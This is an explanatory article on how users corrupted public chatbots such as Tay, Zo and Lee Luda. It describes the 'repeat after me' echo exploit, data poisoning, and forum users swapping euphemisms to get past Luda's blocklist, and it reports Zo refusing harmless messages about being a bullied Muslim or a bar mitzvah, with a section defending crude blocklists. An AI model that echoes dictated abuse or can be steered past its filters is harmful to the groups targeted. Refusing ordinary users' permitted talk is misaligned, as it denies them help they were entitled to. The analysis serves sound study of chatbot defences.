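# How users corrupted chatbots after Tay, and what developers changed

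## What happened to Tay, and how can users corrupt a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. A company that opens one to the public cannot choose who talks to it, and some people will try to make it say something vile or false. The best-known case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, antisemitic and sexist messages. Other public chatbots later had abusive users too, including Zo, Microsoft's replacement for Tay (from December 2016), Lee Luda, from the South Korean company Scatter Lab (2020–21), and Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022).

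User-driven corruption means that users cause a deployed chatbot to produce harmful or false output. They may change the system, so that it then behaves differently towards everyone, or they may only draw out something it could already produce. The public evidence that Twitter users changed Tay by teaching it to be racist is much weaker than the fame of that story suggests.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

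Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research traced the idea to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Tay was a first attempt to find out whether something similar would work in a very different culture. It ran on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The trouble came on Twitter, where anyone could address Tay and everyone could read its answers. Tay gained more than 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

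Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours, users there threw abuse at Tay more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked or that the abuse was altering it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on a command. If someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay agreed and then posted whatever that person wrote next. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan with an example showing that the command worked.

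BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to coax an antisemitic remark out of Tay and got a polite refusal to comment. The same user then started the "repeat after me" game and got the remark. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and Thomas found a prepared answer on Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. These defences amount to a blocklist, a list of words or topics that makes a chatbot refuse or change the subject. The exchange suggests that nobody had applied the blocklist to text a user dictated. Users found a similar gap in a picture game, sending Tay a photograph of Hitler so that it would circle his face and add a caption.

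Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and took Tay offline. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally put it back on Twitter a week later during a test, and Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck posting several times a second that its followers were too fast. Microsoft took it offline again.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Lee's post of 25 March is the fullest explanation Microsoft gave. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. The instructions on 4chan support his claim that the attack was coordinated, at least for the later hours. The "repeat after me" command fits his description of a vulnerability well, though he never named it. He also didn't explain whether or how Tay learned from what users wrote. He wrote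 that Microsoft had expected the AI to improve through contact with more people, which could mean that the program updated itself or that engineers studied the logs afterwards.

A day earlier, Microsoft had given a different account in a statement included in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). It called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns" some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected the interactions some people were having with it. This is the closest Microsoft came in 2016 to saying that abuse had altered Tay. Another statement from the same day, in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), blamed users who had set out to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". That sounds more like users eliciting replies from Tay than altering it.

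Much of the belief that Tay learned on the spot comes from a slogan on its website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Journalists usually quoted only that part, but the sentence, as Product Hunt reproduced it, goes on to say that this makes the experience more personalized for the user. Microsoft also reserved the right to keep anonymized conversations for up to a year to help improve the service. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay recorded a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user volunteered them, in a profile that the user could delete.

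The documents describe a record of each user and a store of conversations saved for later improvements. Neither would let trolls make Tay racist towards strangers within an afternoon. To do that, trolls would have needed Tay to update itself for everybody as messages came in, and Microsoft's website did not explicitly say that it would. For a later article, *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls the Quran Violent*, BuzzFeed News asked Microsoft how Tay had worked, and the company said that this was "part of the special sauce".

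### Echoes, and the tweets that were not echoes

Because Microsoft stayed silent, outsiders worked from the tweets. The Verge searched Tay's timeline and concluded that many of the nastiest messages were copies of what users had dictated. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer claimed to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. Users then cropped their commands out of the screenshots, so that Tay appeared to be speaking for itself. Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he himself called non-random, so his claim about how often this happened is an informed impression that nobody can check.

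Thomas at first wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where it could resurface in conversations with other people. He withdrew this claim in an update because, after some searching, he could not find any dictated text that Tay had reused later. His retraction matters because he had argued for the learning explanation and had looked for evidence to support it. But it is still weak evidence that Tay never reused dictated text, because Microsoft was deleting tweets, Thomas had to recover at least one from Google's cache, and he acknowledged that he had never seen Tay's code.

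He also had a theory about where the command came from. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he pointed to ALICE, an open-source chatbot built from hand-written rules, and inferred that Microsoft had borrowed a rule set like ALICE's and forgotten to remove the echo. The match is imperfect. When Thomas tried the public version of ALICE, "repeat after me" produced only three dots, while a similar command, "repeat this", echoed the user. The finding is not the scientific proof Ottenheimer called it, and Microsoft has not confirmed it. Still, a hand-written rule is a likelier source for such a rigid command than anything Tay picked up in conversation.

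Tay also posted some offensive tweets without being given the command. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses another example, in which Tay was asked whether the Holocaust happened and answered that it was made up. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay mildly, and Tay replied with a sexually violent remark about Taylor Swift.

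Such replies may show that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, as many people concluded, but they could also have come from the public text it was built on. According to Tay's website, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, Tay's primary source was anonymized public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". A system that assembles sentences from a large body of public text will sometimes join Hitler to atheism without a user's prompting, and Thomas interpreted the Gervais tweet this way. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a cancer and declared that it loved feminism. If trolls had steadily converted Tay, its statements ought to have drifted in one direction.

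Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, disagreed about the mechanism. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described Tay as a system that recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them in replies and tweets, which he thought could hardly be called "learning". If he was right, users did change the material Tay drew on. However, he gave no source for this description and was not on the Tay team.

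### How "poisoning" became the accepted account

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning were early to use Tay as an example of data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the material a system trains on. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, cited Tay as evidence that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. In 2020 Microsoft, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE and other partners released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, which Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). According to the "Tay Poisoning" entry on the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group poisoned them.

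The catalogue's account deserves some weight because Microsoft helped to write it, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that the company had drawn on its experience with Tay, so somebody involved may have known how the system worked. But the entry cites only a magazine article and Lee's post, which does not mention training data. The page also credits a reporter or research team for every other incident, including Microsoft's own internal exercises, but credits nobody for Tay.

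In MITRE's later, more specific version, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. Thomas made and retracted the first of these claims in 2016, but it still circulates. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes Tay as training on the messages that Twitter users sent it, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) classifies Tay as a case of data poisoning.

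### The routes by which users can corrupt a chatbot

Part of the confusion comes from using one word, "taught", for several different things that users can do.

The simplest is echoing. A user supplies the words and the chatbot returns them, as Tay did on command. A user can also steer a conversation, with leading questions, a role-play or a long build-up. Chatbots commonly take the earlier turns of a conversation into account when they produce the next reply, so a user who controls those turns has a good deal of influence over what follows. Both are forms of elicitation, which means drawing bad output from a chatbot by what one says to it, without changing the model. (The model is the part of the system that training produces and that turns a message into a reply.)

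A chatbot with long-term memory stores notes about a user and reads them in later turns or conversations. Tay's profile of nicknames and favourite foods was a primitive example. A false or abusive note can distort replies for months, even though the model itself is unchanged.

The remaining ways users can corrupt a chatbot involve its training. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* distinguishes tampering with the data from tampering with its labels, and users can do either. They supply data when the developer trains on their conversations, and labels when it asks them to rate replies. A user who marks an abusive reply as good is giving false feedback. Telling honest ratings from dishonest ones is a separate technical problem.

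| Route | Does the model change? | Does it reach other users? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing | No | Only as readers, if the reply is public | One reply, plus any screenshots |
| Steering one conversation | No | Only as readers, if the conversation is public | Until the conversation ends |
| Writing to memory | No, but the stored notes do | Not normally; yes, if users share a memory | Until someone corrects or deletes the note |
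| Supplying text for training | Yes, once the system trains on it | Yes | Until later training dilutes it or the developer restores an older version |
| Supplying false feedback | Yes, once the system trains on it | Yes | As for training text |

One message can corrupt a chatbot in more than one way. When a user dictated a sentence to Tay, the bot echoed it in a post. If Microsoft had kept that sentence and used it to train the bot the following month, it would have been training text as well.

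### One prank, three outcomes

The developer's handling of user input determines which of these routes users can take. In an invented example, a town council runs a chatbot called Pip for residents. When asked what people from the neighbouring town of Ashby are like, Pip picks at random from 100 harmless stored descriptions. Three hundred pranksters want it to say that people from Ashby are thieves.

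Suppose first that Pip stores nothing users say. One prankster proposes a game in which Pip must repeat each line, dictates the slur, and posts a screenshot of Pip's reply. This is elicitation, and it doesn't change Pip's 100 harmless descriptions, so the next resident who asks about Ashby will still get one of them.

Now suppose that Pip uses online learning, which means that user input updates the system for everyone as it arrives, with no separate training run or review. Each prankster types the slur once, and Pip immediately adds it to its stock of descriptions without anyone at the council looking at it. By evening, 300 of the 400 descriptions are the slur, and a resident who asks an innocent question gets it three times out of four.

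With batch retraining, the developer collects conversations or feedback, filters them, and trains a new version later. Pip logs the 300 messages and keeps answering as before. At the end of the month the council runs a filter that catches 95 per cent of the slurs. Fifteen get through, so the new stock holds 115 descriptions and residents now see the slur about 13 per cent of the time. That is still bad, but the council had a month to notice and could have tested the new version before releasing it. The filter is the weak point, because pranksters who avoid the word "thieves" and advise people to count their change in Ashby may get past it nearly every time.

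Training adjusts a model's numerical settings instead of counting stored phrases, so the arithmetic is never this simple. But the practical difficulty is the same, because a screenshot of Pip insulting Ashby looks identical in all three versions of the story.

### Telling a changed system from an exposed one

Abusive users have corrupted a chatbot if an uninvolved person who sends an ordinary message gets a different reply than they would have if those users had stayed away. The best evidence would come from sending the same neutral messages many times to both the launch-day version and the version from after the abuse, then counting the offensive replies. If the later version gives markedly more of them, and gives fewer once the developer removes the abusive users' contributions, those users changed it.

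Developers seldom publish anything like that, so the later cases will mostly depend on weaker evidence, some of it misleading. An offensive reply to an innocent question does not prove that users corrupted the chatbot, because the original training data can produce one. An increase in offensive replies does not prove it either, because more people go looking for them once word spreads. A chatbot that sends enough messages will also produce many offensive ones without being attacked. If it goes wrong once in a thousand messages, 96,000 tweets would include 96 bad ones, which is enough for a day of headlines.

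Better evidence would first document how users' messages entered the system and show that the timing fits. If the developer retrains monthly, users cannot have changed the model on its first afternoon. Logs that trace an offensive phrase to the people who introduced it are stronger evidence still. Thomas quotes a developer, known only by a forum nickname, whose small chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. In the logs, he traced the bot's new hostility to Asians to one vitriolic user. He left it running, and months later it was much milder but still lapsed occasionally. An anonymous comment is a weak source, but this is the right kind of evidence because the developer could read the logs, identified the user responsible, and saw the effect outlast the conversation that caused it. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* retells a similar account from Anthony Garvan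 about Bot or Not?, a 2014 guessing game whose bot learned from earlier conversations and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Users could therefore corrupt chatbots of the time that learned from conversations.

The dictated tweets fail the test because Tay would have posted any words a user gave it from its first minute online. It is unclear whether the Gervais and Holocaust replies pass. Microsoft was in a position to compare Tay's replies on Wednesday morning with those on Wednesday night, but Lee's post includes no such comparison.

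## What did Microsoft change in Zo, the chatbot that replaced Tay?

Microsoft released Zo on the messaging app Kik on 5 December 2016, a little over eight months after it withdrew Tay. Users could see that Zo, unlike Tay, talked to people in private chats instead of on a public feed and refused to discuss politics, religion or race. It was harder to tell whether Zo learned from its users, and Microsoft again said little about that.

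### From a public feed to private chats

Microsoft opened Zo to everyone on Kik but, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot launches on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat*, admitted people on those three services only by invitation. Tay had also been on Kik, but its trouble came on Twitter, where strangers could see its conversations. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* interpreted the restrictions as an attempt to stop abuse. This is plausible, but Microsoft (2016) did not give that reason when it formally announced Zo on 13 December. Microsoft reported that Zo had by then talked to more than 100,000 people in the United States and that one conversation had lasted almost ten hours.

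In September 2017 Microsoft listed Facebook Messenger, Kik and GroupMe as the places to find Zo. By mid-2018 Zo was also on Skype and on Twitter, the site where Tay had failed, and it had accounts that posted publicly. It is unclear whether Zo answered strangers publicly on Twitter, as Tay had.

*TayTweets with Trolls*, an essay written for a Harvard course, suggested that Microsoft could have limited Tay's learning to private messages, to deny trolls the attention they want. Trolling is less rewarding in a private chat because the troll has to take a screenshot to show anyone else the result. But this doesn't protect the training data, because abuse typed in private chats still enters it if the developer trains on those chats.

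Private chats also made Zo harder for outsiders to check. They could reconstruct Tay's day on Twitter because thousands of its replies were public. Only Microsoft could see more than a handful of Zo's conversations, and most of the public evidence comes from a few reporters and researchers who messaged Zo and published its replies.

### Refusing to talk

In Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* (2016), a reporter asked Zo whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, was racist. Zo replied, "that kinda language is just not a good look". It also refused questions about Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter. After four refusals, the reporter asked what Zo would like to talk about, and it suggested the question of who invented the first pickle. In TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016), another reporter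 only mentioned Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan, and Zo replied that it wasn't interested in discussing politics.

Bloomberg also sent Zo a short animation of Hitler. Zo replied that it could not read that type of file yet, so the missing feature temporarily kept users from exploiting the weakness they had found in Tay's picture game.

Zo refused far more than Tay had. At launch Microsoft said only that Zo had "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation. From the outside this looked like a topic blocklist, because certain words triggered a stock refusal whatever else the message contained. Microsoft had kept its chatbots away from certain topics before. The Harvard essay points to signs that it had programmed Tay not to discuss the killing of Eric Garner, a Black man who died when New York police arrested him in 2014. A week before Zo's release, Microsoft confirmed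 that XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot, filtered some subjects (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*).

### The healthcare question

In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter tested Zo's refusals. When he typed the name of Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, Zo answered, "people can say some awful things when talking politics so i don't discuss". He then asked what Zo thought about healthcare. According to Neowin's *Shades of Tay*, which reproduced the exchange, Zo replied in only its fourth message, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." The reporter also sent only Osama bin Laden's name, and Zo commented on the years of intelligence work that had led to bin Laden's capture.

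Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had taken action to eliminate them. It said the problem was that controversial answers wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to the bot. The company said it was pleased with Zo's progress and would keep it running. It also said that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, and that Zo got its personality from training on publicly available conversations and "some private chats".

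The healthcare question shows a basic weakness in checking what the user says. The program compares the words in each message with the blocklist, sends a refusal if it finds a match, and otherwise passes the message to the part of the system that produces a reply. "Sarah palin" matches the list, but a question about healthcare contains nothing objectionable. The offensive material appears in the reply, so a blocklist that checks only the user's words can't catch it.

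Developers can also check the chatbot's replies against a list, and Microsoft may have done so. But a list containing "Quran" would miss "quaran" unless someone had added that misspelling. Adding "healthcare" to the list of forbidden topics would stop this exchange, but it would also block every sensible conversation about healthcare, and Zo could still give the same reply to a question about something else, such as yoga.

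The wording also suggests that the reply came from one side of somebody else's argument about Islam, which the system wrongly matched to a question about medicine. Nobody practises healthcare "peacefully", and the "it" in Zo's sentence refers to nothing in the reporter's question. The word "practise" may have caused the match, since both doctors and believers practise something, but this is a guess.

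Later that month Zo embarrassed Microsoft by criticizing Windows, a subject its blocklist was even less likely to cover. Neowin reported that when asked whether it liked Windows, Zo replied that it didn't even want Windows 10 because it was used to Windows 7. Other prompts got more favorable answers, and a common one was "I run Windows 10 on my Gaming PC". Zo had no gaming PC, and these replies, too, look like sentences people wrote about their own lives. They also contradict each other about Windows, as one would expect of remarks collected from many people.

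XiaoIce, the Chinese system, had similar trouble that summer. Darrow (2017), citing the Financial Times, reported in Fortune that the internet company Tencent removed the chatbot, known in Chinese as XiaoBing, from its chat app after screenshots showed it saying that its "China dream is to go to America". Microsoft had already confirmed that it filtered topics in China, where an unwelcome political answer could get the chatbot removed from a very large platform, but the filter did not block this answer.

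### Harmless messages that Zo refused

Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who talked to Zo on and off for more than a year, had the opposite complaint. In *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (Quartz, 2018), she reported that when she told Zo she sometimes got bullied, it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she said she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion, or told her to stop talking politics. If she kept pressing it on forbidden subjects, it left the conversation.

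Stuart-Ulin also found the ban uneven. Zo dismissed her when she mentioned that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but "We have church on Sunday" got a casual reply about having to go to work afterwards. She pointed out that Zo's audience was teenagers, who have far more reason than trolls to mention a bar mitzvah. Microsoft declined to tell her why the term produced a refusal.

These paired messages are better evidence than a single bad screenshot because they differ by only a few words but got completely different replies. But they come from one person's conversations, and nobody outside Microsoft could count how often Zo refused this way.

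*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) explains how such mistakes arise. Its example is wordfilter, a publicly available blocklist for Twitter bots, which discards any post containing a listed string of letters. A list may include a short string to catch several variants of a slur, but "paki" also matches "Pakistan", and "homo" matches "homogenous". Kazemi, who created wordfilter, said he was willing to lose words like these to let fewer slurs through. Schlesinger and colleagues object that Pakistan is an entire country, and that a bot that cannot mention it treats its people and their descendants abroad as invisible.

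They also argue that deleting words cannot remove racism, because racism does not reside in particular words. In one of their conversations with Zo, for example, they discussed A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group that draws on First Nations music, and asked Zo to look the group up. When they then asked what it thought, in a message with a typo, Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an indigenous people from the southeastern United States. They found this disrespectful because it treated one indigenous nation as interchangeable with another. No sensible blocklist would contain the word "Choctaw", and banning it would repeat the problem with "Pakistan".

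The paper instead suggests training chatbots on conversations in which people talk about race in many different ways, including respectfully. It also suggests handing a conversation over to specialised bots when the first one can't handle it. These proposals address the actual problem but require much more labour than a list, and the paper does not test whether a chatbot built this way would withstand people trying to provoke it.

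### The case for a crude list

A company might accept many needless refusals to prevent a few bigoted replies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 messages mention the word "Muslim" and 50 of them are attempts to provoke an insult. With the word on its blocklist, the chatbot refuses all 1,000, including 950 from people who meant no harm. Without it, those 950 people get an ordinary conversation, but if one in five of the attempts succeeds, the chatbot produces ten bigoted replies. Screenshots of ten such replies can end a product, as Microsoft had learned with Tay in March, while most of the 950 people refused will just think the bot is rude or stupid.

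This reasoning favours the company. The people Zo turns away are disproportionately Muslim or Jewish, and they are turned away because of a defence against people who want to insult them. Still, the ten bigoted replies would hurt the same groups, and a developer who can't reliably distinguish bait from ordinary talk has to choose one kind of error or the other. Even Quartz conceded that humans can struggle to tell a casual remark about Jews from an antisemitic one.

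Lists are also practical because a developer can add a word in minutes without retraining anything, and a patient troll cannot argue a fixed rule away over a long conversation. Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo became milder about some of the terms Quartz had raised. It began trying to change the subject after "Jews" or "Arabs", though it still eventually left the conversation. Other refusals had barely changed in a year. A sudden change to only some terms suggests that somebody had edited the rules, although Microsoft described its methods more broadly, as a mixture of "machine learning, semantic models, rules and real-time human injection".

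Kazemi's argument is stronger for the bots he had in mind than for Zo. When a bot that posts its own jokes on Twitter discards one because it contains "Pakistan", nobody notices the loss. Zo applied its restrictions to users' messages, and its refusals were often scornful. Microsoft could have kept the same list and written kinder replies. If a girl said she was bullied for being Muslim, Zo could have replied "I'm sorry, what happened?" without giving an opinion of Islam. That reply would have been safe after almost any message about bullying.

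The blocklist may have helped Zo last for years, when Tay lasted only hours, but it may never have faced a serious test. Microsoft had also moved most of the conversation out of public view, and it said that nobody organised an attack on Zo in its first seven months.

### Did Zo learn from its users?

At launch, Microsoft said that Zo was built from "the vast social content of the Internet" and that it "learns from human interactions". News reports repeated this, and some added that Tay had done the same. The phrase "learns from human interactions" was as vague as Microsoft's remarks about Tay, and could even describe a chatbot that had learned only from other people's conversations before its release.

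Microsoft was more specific in 2017, when it mentioned "private chats" to BuzzFeed News, but it did not say whose they were. In 2018 a spokesperson told Quartz that the Zo team reviewed users' concerns "in addition to learning from her conversations with people". Taken literally, this means that the team did the learning. The spokesperson also said that the team "takes learnings and rolls out new capabilities methodologically", which sounds more like batch retraining, or staff studying the logs, than online learning.

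Microsoft built Zo on the technology behind XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot, and Rinna, its Japanese one. The closest thing to a technical description of Zo is a paper about XiaoIce by four Microsoft employees, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). The paper lists the United States among the five countries where XiaoIce ran under various names, and gives Facebook Messenger as its platform there. The American version was presumably Zo.

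XiaoIce was largely a retrieval chatbot, which picks its replies from a stored collection instead of composing them. Microsoft first filled the collection with exchanges from social networks, forums and news comments, each stored as a message paired with its reply. After launching XiaoIce in May 2014, the company began adding the chatbot's conversations with users. By May 2018, these conversations had supplied more than 30 billion pairs and were the source of 70 per cent of XiaoIce's responses.

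Microsoft filtered what people typed before adding it to XiaoIce's collection of message-reply pairs. Zhou and colleagues explain that software labelled each pair with details such as topic, emotion, opinion and what was known about the user. It kept only pairs whose replies were empathetic and suited XiaoIce's character, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. The team also removed pairs with personal information, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes. For each new message, the system searched for up to 400 stored replies that might fit, and a separate program ranked them. XiaoIce also had a neural response generator that composed new replies word by word, but Microsoft trained it on the same collection of pairs.

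Users could therefore affect what XiaoIce said to strangers, at least in principle. If someone drew an ugly reply from it and the filter missed the exchange, that exchange could enter the collection and supply a reply to someone else. Even a filter that missed only one bad pair per 100,000 stored would leave 300,000 of them among 30 billion.

The paper does not specify how often Microsoft added new conversations, so it is unclear whether a user's words could come back the same day or only after a later update. It also does not specify whether XiaoIce reused only its own half of old conversations or the users' half as well. If it reused only its own half, it would mostly repeat lines it had already used, and trolls would influence which lines were available. If it also reused the users' half, a troll could write a sentence that XiaoIce later sent to somebody else.

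According to the paper, XiaoIce relied on retrieval until its fifth generation, in August 2017, when Microsoft introduced the neural generator. If Zo followed the same timetable, its reply about the Quran a month earlier was a stored sentence that the system had retrieved for the wrong question. This would explain the stray "it" and the misspelling, which a filter like XiaoIce's should have removed. The sentence might have come from an Internet forum or a user's chat, but only Microsoft could have checked.

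The reply most likely came from an ordinary argument about religion that was already in Zo's material. The reporter had asked an ordinary question, not a leading one, and there is no sign that abusive users had planted the reply. Microsoft probably used people's chats with Zo to improve it, given what the company told Quartz and how it built XiaoIce, but nobody has shown that those chats made Zo worse.

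The XiaoIce design also makes more believable the common claim that Tay's main database grew by absorbing its conversations with users. Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, make this claim but don't say how they know. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the trolls' words reached other users in the 16 hours before Microsoft withdrew Tay.

Lauren Kunze, the chief executive of another chatbot company, Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything new before a bot used it with everyone. She said that trolls from 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot on the platform, and had failed. Kunze was promoting her own product, and Quartz offered no independent check of this claim. The method makes sense, but no staff could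 read 30 billion pairs, so a company whose bots learned on XiaoIce's scale had to let software approve most of the material.

### Zo's closure

Microsoft closed Zo in stages in 2019. Zo stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March, and had stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik by 7 March. Microsoft discontinued it on Facebook and on Samsung phones sold by AT&T on 19 July, and on GroupMe by 7 September.

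Microsoft does not appear to have given a public reason for closing Zo. The Quartz article came out seven months before the first closures, too early to suggest a direct response, and no scandal like Tay's preceded them. Microsoft may have decided that Zo cost too much, or that it had learned what it wanted from what a spokesperson called an "incubation". It is also unclear what happened to the records of the more than 100 million conversations that Microsoft said Zo had held by the summer of 2018.

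## Was Lee Luda corrupted by its users or by its training data?

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, opened its chatbot Lee Luda to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 11 January 2021. By then users had posted screenshots of Luda calling lesbians disgusting and Black people creepy. Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences that young women had written in private messages, and according to the company's chief executive, what users typed was not yet going into its training. It is therefore unlikely that users taught Luda to talk like this, though many people believed they had. Users did get round its filter to draw sexual talk out of it, and they shared their methods with each other.

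### Twenty days on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab gave Luda (spelled Iruda in some English-language reports) the character of a 20-year-old female university student and encouraged people to chat with it every day, as they would with a friend. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) says it was an instant success with young Koreans because it could chat like a real person, using acronyms and slang. Yonhap dates the launch to 23 December, while The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) gives 22 December.

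In early January people noticed users of some online forums posting sexual conversations with Luda. On 8 January Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, answered the public's questions on the development team's blog. He wrote that he had expected the controversy and that Luda, like a human, would need time to learn how to behave, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). The next day Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the web portal Daum, posted a screenshot of Luda's remarks about lesbians and called on the company to suspend the service.

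Scatter Lab suspended Luda on the afternoon of Monday 11 January. It apologised for the discriminatory remarks and promised to bring Luda back after improving it, as Bu reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. By then the company was also in trouble over the private messages it had used to build Luda.

It is unclear how many people talked to Luda. Yonhap and The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) put the number at more than 750,000, but Moon's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* (2021) gave 320,000 users and 70 million chats. None of these articles explained who had counted or how. The higher user count may include people who tried Luda only once.

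### How Luda chose a reply

The sentences came from Science of Love, an app Scatter Lab launched in 2016. People gave the app their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and it estimated the affection between them and the other person. Scatter Lab also collected conversations through an older app, Text At.

The clearest description of how Scatter Lab used the messages comes from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which fined the company in April 2021. The commission was investigating the company's use of personal data, not Luda's offensive remarks, so it had no particular reason to favour either explanation of them. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a Korean law-journal note, summarises its findings. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people. It also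 put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties in a separate response database, from which Luda selected one sentence at a time.

Scatter Lab cited 10 billion conversations, which is probably the same collection, rounded. Reports also disagree about the unit. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) counts 9.4 billion "conversations", while the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* counts "messages". Messages or sentences are more plausible, since 9.4 billion divided among 600,000 people is more than 15,000 each.

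Luda was therefore a retrieval chatbot, as XiaoIce mostly was. In a post that Moon quotes, Scatter Lab said that an algorithm found the best response for the context. In an invented example, a user writes that he has had a terrible day, and the program replies "oh no, what happened?", which a woman once typed to her boyfriend about something else. The model learned which remarks tend to follow which by training on billions of sentences, and it took its replies from the response database.

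Luda was so convincing because a real person had written its lines. But a reused sentence could lose its original subject and take on a new one from the user's question. Bu and Moon give what looks like the same exchange about disability in two translations. In Bu's version, a user asks what if someone is disabled, and Luda replies, "They inevitably have to die." In Moon's version, the user asks what Luda would do if it were disabled, and it replies, "I'd rather die," which is a thoughtless remark about oneself rather than a monstrous one about other people. Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so the stored words may not have specified who should die, and the woman who wrote them might have been complaining about an exam.

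The same may be true of the remark about lesbians. In the screenshot Lee posted, the user asked Luda why it was sensitive about lesbians and why it disliked them. Luda answered that it really hated "that", which seemed low-class and gave it goosebumps. The newspaper's translation adds the word "homosexuality" in brackets, presumably because Luda's reply did not contain it. A woman could have written this about lesbians or about something else, and only Scatter Lab could look up the original conversation.

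Retrieval can also make sentences that are rare in the database common in answers about a particular topic. As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million stored sentences fit a question about lesbians, and that 200 of those are hostile. Only two in every million stored sentences would be a problem, and an engineer reading a random sample would almost certainly miss them. But if the program treated all the fitting sentences alike, a user who asked Luda about lesbians would get a hostile answer one time in five.

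### Getting past the filter

Scatter Lab had a blocklist of sexual and other unacceptable words. It told Bu's newspaper, the Asia Business Daily, that during Luda's beta test it had added a filter whenever it found a discriminatory term or hateful expression. It kept adding words after the public launch.

Users soon found gaps in the blocklist. On some forums they asked each other how far Luda would go and posted instructions for turning it into a "sex slave", with screenshots as proof. Choi reports in *"Looks Like Lesbian Genitalia"… 'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* that when the blocklist stopped an explicit word, users switched to a euphemism. Kim conceded in his post of 8 January that no list of keywords could block every inappropriate conversation.

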